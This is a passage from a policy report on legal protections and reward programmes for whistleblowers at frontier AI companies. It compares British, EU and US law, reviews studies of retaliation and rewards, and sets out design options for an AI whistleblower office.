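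Section 43J does not require a contract to mention the exception. Anthropic's agreement with Neel Nanda did mention it, but an engineer who reads an unqualified ban may reasonably believe it has no exceptions. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that broad NDAs discourage people from reporting problems even when a company could not enforce the agreements.

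### The new limits on NDAs

From January 2027, Britain will have a much simpler rule for some other secrets. The government announced on 24 November, in the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight* (2026), that victims of crime will be free to talk to anyone, including journalists, even if they have signed an NDA. In new NDAs between workers and employers, confidentiality clauses will also be void to the extent that they stop someone from discussing harassment they experienced or saw at work.

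The workplace rule comes from the Employment Rights Act 2025. Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* explains that the Act also covers discrimination and how an employer responds to a complaint. The Act does not apply to existing agreements. It provides for "excepted agreements", and the government consulted on their terms for part of 2026.

A DeepMind recruit who signs an ordinary agreement next year will therefore be able to tell a newspaper that her manager harassed a colleague without checking whether she has told the right official first. But she will still have to meet the conditions for going to the press if she wants to say that a model could cause an epidemic.

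#### Sarah Wynn-Williams and AI insiders

Two days after the announcement, Sarah Wynn-Williams gave the annual Orwell Lecture in London. She had been Facebook's director of global public policy until the company (now Meta) fired her in 2017. *Emily Maitlis's diary* (Maitlis, 2026) reports that Wynn-Williams asked where the new limits leave employees of large technology companies who learn things that terrify them. Maitlis, a journalist, thought first of people at Anthropic, Google or Meta who believe they have seen a risk to humanity's existence.

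The government could extend the harassment rule to void any clause that stops an employee from warning the public about a serious danger from AI. The main advantage would be certainty, since an engineer would not have to predict whether a tribunal would find her choice of newspaper reasonable.

However, a description of harassment rarely contains anything a criminal could use, whereas a warning about an AI model might include instructions for getting round its safeguards. An extended rule would need to exclude such details. It would also have to define "serious danger", which would bring back some of the uncertainty.

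A rule covering only new contracts would do little for the DeepMind staff who are protesting now, because Google has already changed the contracts of new hires. To help the protesters, the rule would have to apply to existing contracts, which governments are usually reluctant to rewrite because each side may have given something up for the other's promise. This objection is weaker for a standard lifelong ban on criticism in an employment contract than for a settlement in which a company paid a particular person for her silence.

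Meta has enforced such a promise against Wynn-Williams. When she left the company, she signed a severance agreement in which she agreed not to disparage it. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a critical memoir, and within two days, Maitlis writes, Meta had obtained an emergency arbitration order that barred her from promoting it. Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole* adds that Meta tried and failed to stop the book's publication. In her lecture, Wynn-Williams had to avoid directly describing what she saw at Facebook.

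Meta says she broke her agreement and wrote a book full of inaccuracies, according to Fortune (2026). She has sued to have the order lifted, arguing that she signed under duress. In the lawsuit, she says Meta wants $50,000 for each breach, so ten interviews could cost her $500,000.

The British rules on protected disclosures probably wouldn't have covered her, because she worked mainly in the United States. Even if she had worked in Britain, a tribunal might have found that she wrote the book partly for personal gain. Her case also shows that DeepMind staff have reason to worry about a clause even if a company has so far chosen not to enforce it.

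### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires every member state to protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws. Article 87 of the EU AI Act extends the directive to breaches of that act. According to the law firm Kinstellar, this protection applies from 2 August 2026. Before then, the directive protected a report about AI only if it also concerned a subject such as product safety or data protection.

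The EU amended the AI Act just before that date. Cooley notes that the amendments took effect on 27 July and extended several deadlines. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and education, now apply from December 2027 or August 2028. The amendments do not seem to have delayed the protection for whistleblowers. But until the postponed rules apply, an employee at a company that sells hiring software will have fewer breaches to report.

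Companies that make general-purpose AI models have had duties under the EU's AI Act since August 2025. Those with the most capable models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks to the public, and report serious incidents. Ignoring a danger may therefore breach the act, so the EU's requirement that disclosures concern a breach restricts employees of frontier AI companies less than it first appears to.

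#### Where to report, and who has to prove what

The directive encourages employees to report inside the company first but lets them go straight to a public authority. They can go public if they have told an authority and it has not taken appropriate action in time, normally within three months. They can also go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to think that the breach is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, for instance because the damage could be irreversible. The same applies if they have good reason to expect retaliation for reporting to the authorities, or to think that the authorities will not deal with the problem.

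One of the authorities for AI is the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. It runs an online tool that accepts anonymous reports and supporting documents in any EU language, according to Kinstellar. Its staff can ask further questions through a secure inbox. If a company later works out who sent an anonymous report, the directive still protects that person.

The directive reverses the usual burden of proof. An employee has to show that she made a report and then suffered harm, such as dismissal. The court must then presume the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves it had proper grounds.

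No agreement can waive these rights. A person who reasonably believes that revealing information is necessary to expose a breach is not liable for breaking an NDA or disclosing a trade secret. The directive also covers former employees, contractors and job applicants.

#### What EU law leaves out

The directive does not protect an employee who warns of a danger if the company's conduct neither breaks an EU rule nor defeats a rule's purpose. If a company made a reckless decision while meeting all its duties under the AI Act, an employee who revealed it would have to rely on national law. Some countries protect more kinds of disclosure than the directive requires. Ireland, where Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have offices, protects reports of danger to health or safety much as Britain does.

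The AI Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so the directive would not normally have covered complaints about Google's contract with the Pentagon. The text of the act that Osborne Clarke (2026) published after the amendments still excludes models made and used solely for scientific research. A company might argue that this exclusion covers a powerful model it has not released.

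The greatest gap is that most employees of frontier AI companies work in the United States. Anyone can send a report to the AI Office, but an engineer in San Francisco who did so would need American law to protect her from dismissal. DeepMind's London staff are also outside the directive, since Britain left the EU before member states had to apply it. They could tell the AI Office about a breach of the AI Act, but the office is not a prescribed person in Britain, so British law would protect them only if they met the same conditions that apply to disclosures to a journalist.

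### Compared with the United States

Protection under American law depends much more on where an employee works and what her job is. Of the laws in the table, only Britain's could protect the hypothetical engineer when she told a newspaper about a danger that involved no breach of the law.

| | Britain | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover a danger that breaks no rule? | Yes, if it threatens health or safety | No, though some member states do | Not under federal law for private employees; California covers some risk staff, and New York covers employees in general |
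| Who has to prove the reason for retaliation? | The employer, except in some dismissal cases | The employer | It varies; under SB 53, the employer once the employee shows that her report contributed |
| Is a gag clause void? | Yes, as far as it blocks a protected disclosure | Yes, as far as it blocks a report or publication that the directive protects | Only for particular disclosures, such as reports to the SEC |

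## How well whistleblower programmes work

A whistleblower programme here means a government scheme that takes reports from a whole industry and protects or pays the people who make them. Legal protection helps the public only if insiders use it and somebody acts on what they report. The whistleblower laws that cover AI dangers are so new that nobody seems to have measured whether this happens at AI companies. The evidence comes from older industries, and most of the best evidence concerns fraud, because American programmes have long paid people to report it.

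### Thirty well-known cases

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied past whistleblowers to help governments design a whistleblower programme for AI. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists, kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. For each case, they spent between an hour and a half and three hours reading, mostly interviews and news reports, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the employer, the wrongdoing and the aftermath.

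Beri and Baker gave a range where the sources were unclear. They found retaliation in 17 cases and could not tell in three others, so the rate is 57 to 67 percent. Employers unjustly dismissed 20 to 30 percent of the whistleblowers, and at least four people received death threats. Speaking up harmed the careers of 43 to 57 percent and helped those of 17 to 30 percent.

At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. At least a third also had a grudge, and 27 percent had a financial motive, although only four used a legal process that could have led to a reward. Whistleblowers like to present themselves as selfless, so Beri and Baker compared several people's accounts and considered why colleagues had kept quiet. They still had to judge motives largely from journalism.

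Half of the whistleblowers first told someone inside the organisation, but at least 83 percent eventually told someone outside it. Alex Turner and Sofia Liguori did much the same at Google. In at least 40 percent of cases, the whistleblower had doubted that anyone would act on the report, and fear of retaliation was about as common. An office that visibly investigates the reports it receives might reduce that doubt, which a law against retaliation does not address.

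Because the study includes only people who spoke out, it can't show why they did so when others didn't. If most of the colleagues who kept quiet also had moral qualms, those qualms explain very little. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity, but the lists favour famous cases and may miss sources who were never identified. The sample is also so small that, even if it were representative of all whistleblowers, chance alone could put the retaliation rate off by about 17 percentage points in either direction.

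David Lochridge, one of the 30, had a problem that AI safety staff would recognise. In 2018 he warned that Titan, a submersible his employer OceanGate was building, was unsafe. OceanGate dismissed him and sued him for breaking his NDA. He had also gone to the federal workplace safety agency, but the company kept diving, and in 2023 Titan imploded, killing the five people on board.

### What money and protection change

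*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to identify who exposed it. Employees did so in 17 percent of cases, auditors in 10 percent and the SEC in 7 percent.

Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The likely reason is the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep up to 30 percent of the money recovered. The American government pays for a lot of health care, so fraud there often qualifies. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, but the gap remained after Dyck and colleagues controlled for some of them.

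They found no sign that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection for employees had made any difference. The law dates from 2002 and their data end in 2004, so this is weak evidence that protection doesn't work, though it suggests that protection without money may not bring quick results.

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) tests the effect of rewards using three appeals court decisions made between 1994 and 2007. The decisions increased what whistleblowers could expect to earn under the False Claims Act, but only in the parts of the country those courts covered. Courts there then received 6.9 percent more whistleblower lawsuits than they otherwise would have. The share of cases that ended in a settlement rose by about 3 percent, and the Justice Department spent longer investigating. This suggests that the extra lawsuits were not mostly opportunistic,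 since opportunistic lawsuits should have lowered the share that settled.

Rewards may also deter wrongdoing. Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* reports that Philip Berger and Heemin Lee found the SEC's reward programme had made corporate financial fraud 12 to 22 percent less likely. According to whistleblower.law's *New Economic Study*, the economist Jetson Leder-Luis estimated that $1.9 billion in False Claims Act settlements had saved Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, almost $19 billion by deterring further fraud.

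All of this concerns illegal conduct that usually leaves a trail of payments. Rewards might well also expose an AI company that faked a safety test required by law. But rewards tied to fines would do nothing about dangerous conduct that is legal, because there would be no fine to share.

### The SEC's tips and awards

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects if their information leads to a case with penalties above $1 million. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), it received about 27,000 tips that year and awarded more than $60 million to 48 people. Excluding about 12,000 tips sent by two individuals, there were more than 300 tips for each award recipient. This is only a rough guide to the odds, because awards are usually for tips from earlier years.

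The SEC's whistleblower awards rose in the year to September 2026. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports 65 awards worth more than $158 million in total, or about $2.4 million each on average. But the SEC's enforcement declined further. The agency brought 348 actions and obtained about $1.1 billion, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). Since awards are a share of penalties, whistleblowers may receive less in a few years. An AI programme built the same way would also pay less whenever a government fined AI companies less.

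### How common retaliation is

Other studies found even higher rates of retaliation than Beri and Baker did. Dyck and colleagues found that 82 percent of the employees named in their fraud cases said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly, but the group had only 17 people. In the much larger set of lawsuits studied by Dey and colleagues, employees reported no retaliation in just 21 percent of cases. More than a third said the company had fired them, and only 6 percent said it had opened an internal investigation.

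These figures overstate the risk of raising a concern at work. An engineer whose manager thanks her and fixes the problem has no reason to sue, and no journalist will write about her. The figures describe people whose disputes became serious enough to reach a court or a newspaper, and rely heavily on those people's own accounts.

The lasting damage to whistleblowers' careers seems smaller. Among 89 whistleblowers whose careers Dey and colleagues could follow online, the average person found a new job in about a year, and 52 percent found one at least as good as the last. In a larger group, whistleblowers' incomes were up to 8.6 percent lower than those of similar colleagues, a loss of about $6,500 a year. The researchers estimated income from the neighbourhood where each person lived, so they would have missed a large pay cut if the person didn't move house. They estimated the expected reward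 at about $140,000, enough to cover such a loss for more than 20 years.

### What an AI engineer stands to lose

AI engineers at the leading companies earn far more than the typical employee in these lawsuits, so they have more to lose. Suppose an engineer knows that her company skipped a safety test required by law. The example makes these assumptions:

- She has $1.5 million of equity that has not vested, and would lose it if the company dismissed her.
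- She would also lose $300,000 in pay while looking for another job.
- The chance that the company dismisses her for reporting is one in three, a little below the rate in the False Claims Act lawsuits.
- The chance that her report leads to a fine is one in four. Slightly under 30 percent of those lawsuits ended in a settlement.
- Whether she is dismissed does not affect whether there is a fine.

If she is dismissed, she loses $1.8 million. Reporting therefore costs her $600,000 on average, before any reward.

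California's SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward, and its largest fine is $1 million. Consider­ing a whistleblower who expects to lose $600,000 by reporting, a one-in-four chance of receiving 30 percent of that fine, or $300,000, would be worth $75,000 on average. She would still expect to lose $525,000. To break even, she would need a reward of $2.4 million, which is 30 percent of an $8 million fine.

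| What the programme offers | Her average result | Her result if the company dismisses her and pays no fine |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −$600,000 | −$1.8 million |
| 30 percent of a $1 million fine | −$525,000 | −$1.8 million |
| 30 percent of an $8 million fine | $0 | −$1.8 million |
| Full compensation for lost pay and equity | $0 | $0 |

Even with the larger reward, she has a one in four chance of losing her job and getting nothing, because a third of reports lead to dismissal and three quarters don't lead to a fine (1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4). Guaranteed compensation costs the programme the same on average, $600,000 per report, but removes this risk, so most people with a family to support would prefer it.

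As with independent reviews of dismissals, a programme would need to limit compensation to people who made a reasonable report before any disciplinary process began. It would also need to pay them quickly, because they could not cover next month's rent with compensation promised after five years in court.

The example leaves out anything she might win by suing the company, as well as the value she places on doing the right thing. An engineer whose equity has already vested and can be sold would risk much less.

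### Designing an office for AI

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists whistleblower programmes among six ways for countries to check that others are following rules on AI. Such programmes need no new technology and could start soon, but the paper describes their effectiveness as unclear because it depends on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal they are. If each person independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting a violation, one known to 100 people has an 87 percent chance of being reported, compared with 6 percent for one known to three people.

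#### Who receives and judges the reports

Whoever receives a tip needs the power to demand the company's records, since a tip alone rarely proves anything. They must also pick out the important tips, because good information can get lost among poor ones, as Casey and Niblett warn in *Noise Reduction*. The paper compares programmes run through an agency with those run through the courts. Filing a lawsuit takes more effort than sending a tip, which discourages frivolous reports. But most whistleblower suits under the False Claims Act stay secret for about two years while the government investigates, which could be too slow if a dangerous AI model is due for release next week.

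*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests copying a system for urgent warnings that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The paper is about a hypothetical government project to build AGI, but an office that deals with private companies would need something similar.

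Delivering a report quickly doesn't help if the person who reads it can't tell whether a failed test matters. Hastings-Woodhouse wants technical experts on the board that oversees the project, with the authority to block important decisions. An AI whistleblower office would also need technical experts, and would have to compete with AI companies to hire them. The SEC's example is discouraging. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the agency has had only 30 to 50 staff to sift tens of thousands of tips a year.

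#### Secrets and anonymity

An office that collected reports from every frontier AI company would hold a list of the companies' weaknesses, which would make it a target for foreign spies. Baker and colleagues envision narrowly limited, confidential reports. In practice, an engineer could first describe the problem in general terms, and the office could then inspect the technical evidence on the company's premises without keeping a copy.

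Beri and Baker recommend letting people report anonymously, through a lawyer or an online platform. Anonymous reporting may not protect an employee enough when only a few people know about a test. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving a worried employee a surrogate to argue her case. The surrogate could answer technical questions without revealing who had asked for help, and the project would have to resolve the concern, not just record it.

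#### Who is covered, and what happens to false reports

A programme limited to employees would miss many useful reports. Customers, contractors, competitors, outside auditors and other non-employees filed 591, or about 31 percent, of the 1,926 lawsuits for which Dey and colleagues obtained court documents. The equivalents in AI would be contractors who test models, companies that rent out computing power, and evaluators such as METR.

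The SEC can permanently bar someone who makes three or more frivolous claims for an award, and it barred five people in fiscal 2025. An AI office could likewise exclude people who waste its time and punish deliberate lies. Punishing honest mistakes would be unwise, because an engineer often cannot know whether a danger is real until someone with more information investigates. Beri and Baker suggest that the office also advise people who are unsure whether they have reasonable grounds to report.

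#### How much to pay

Beri and Baker would start from the SEC's reward rate of 10 to 30 percent. Unless fines were very large, they would set a higher rate for AI, because whistleblowers may give up lucrative careers. The reward must stay below the fine. Otherwise a company and an employee could agree that the company will break the law and the employee will report it. The company would pay the fine, and the two would share the larger reward.

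One proposal is to pay smaller rewards to people such as auditors, whose job is already to find problems, and to introduce the programme gradually. If whistleblowers could earn huge rewards, companies might fight harder against other rules, including audits.

### Objections to paying whistleblowers

Rewards could encourage false alarms. Most whistleblower lawsuits under the False Claims Act end without a settlement, and companies must spend time and money defending themselves. But larger rewards did not lower the share that settled, and Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) saw no excess of frivolous lawsuits in health care. Beri and Baker add that false reports weaken a law mainly when they succeed, because a company that expects a fine whether or not it obeys has little reason to obey. This is right about fines, but an investigation can do harm even if it clears the company, for instance by delaying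 a useful model for months.

Business groups also worry that employees will go straight to the government. The Institute for Legal Reform's *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020) would limit the reward to 10 percent for anyone who sued without first using the company's internal reporting system, and would cap all rewards at $15 million. Dey and colleagues found no fall in internal reporting when rewards rose. The SEC encourages people to report internally first by paying more to those who do.

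A related fear is that colleagues will stop confiding in each other if any of them might be gathering evidence for a payout. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI had a similar worry about leaks, but none of these studies measured the effect. A reward that grows with the fine may also tempt someone to wait while the wrongdoing gets worse. The SEC reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay in fiscal 2025, but reducing an award would not undo the harm if the delay had allowed an AI disaster.

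The danger of leaks to rivals or foreign states is hard to assess, because research on fraud offers little evidence about it. If the office that receives reports has poor security, it could make theft easier. But some of the most valuable reports would be about a company's own poor security, as Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo was. Employees who have an official channel they trust also have less reason to go to a newspaper.

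Finally, money might displace moral motives, so that people who would have spoken out of duty start to ask what they will be paid. Beri and Baker cite a review that found conflicting results in experiments on this question. They also cite *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010), which studied 26 people who had sued under the False Claims Act. All of them could hope for a large reward, but the motives they gave most often were integrity, justice and altruism. People may flatter themselves when they look back, but half of this group also reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia, which is a lot to suffer for an uncertain reward. Compensation limited to actual losses is less likely to attract people who only want money, because it would leave them no richer than if they had said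 nothing.
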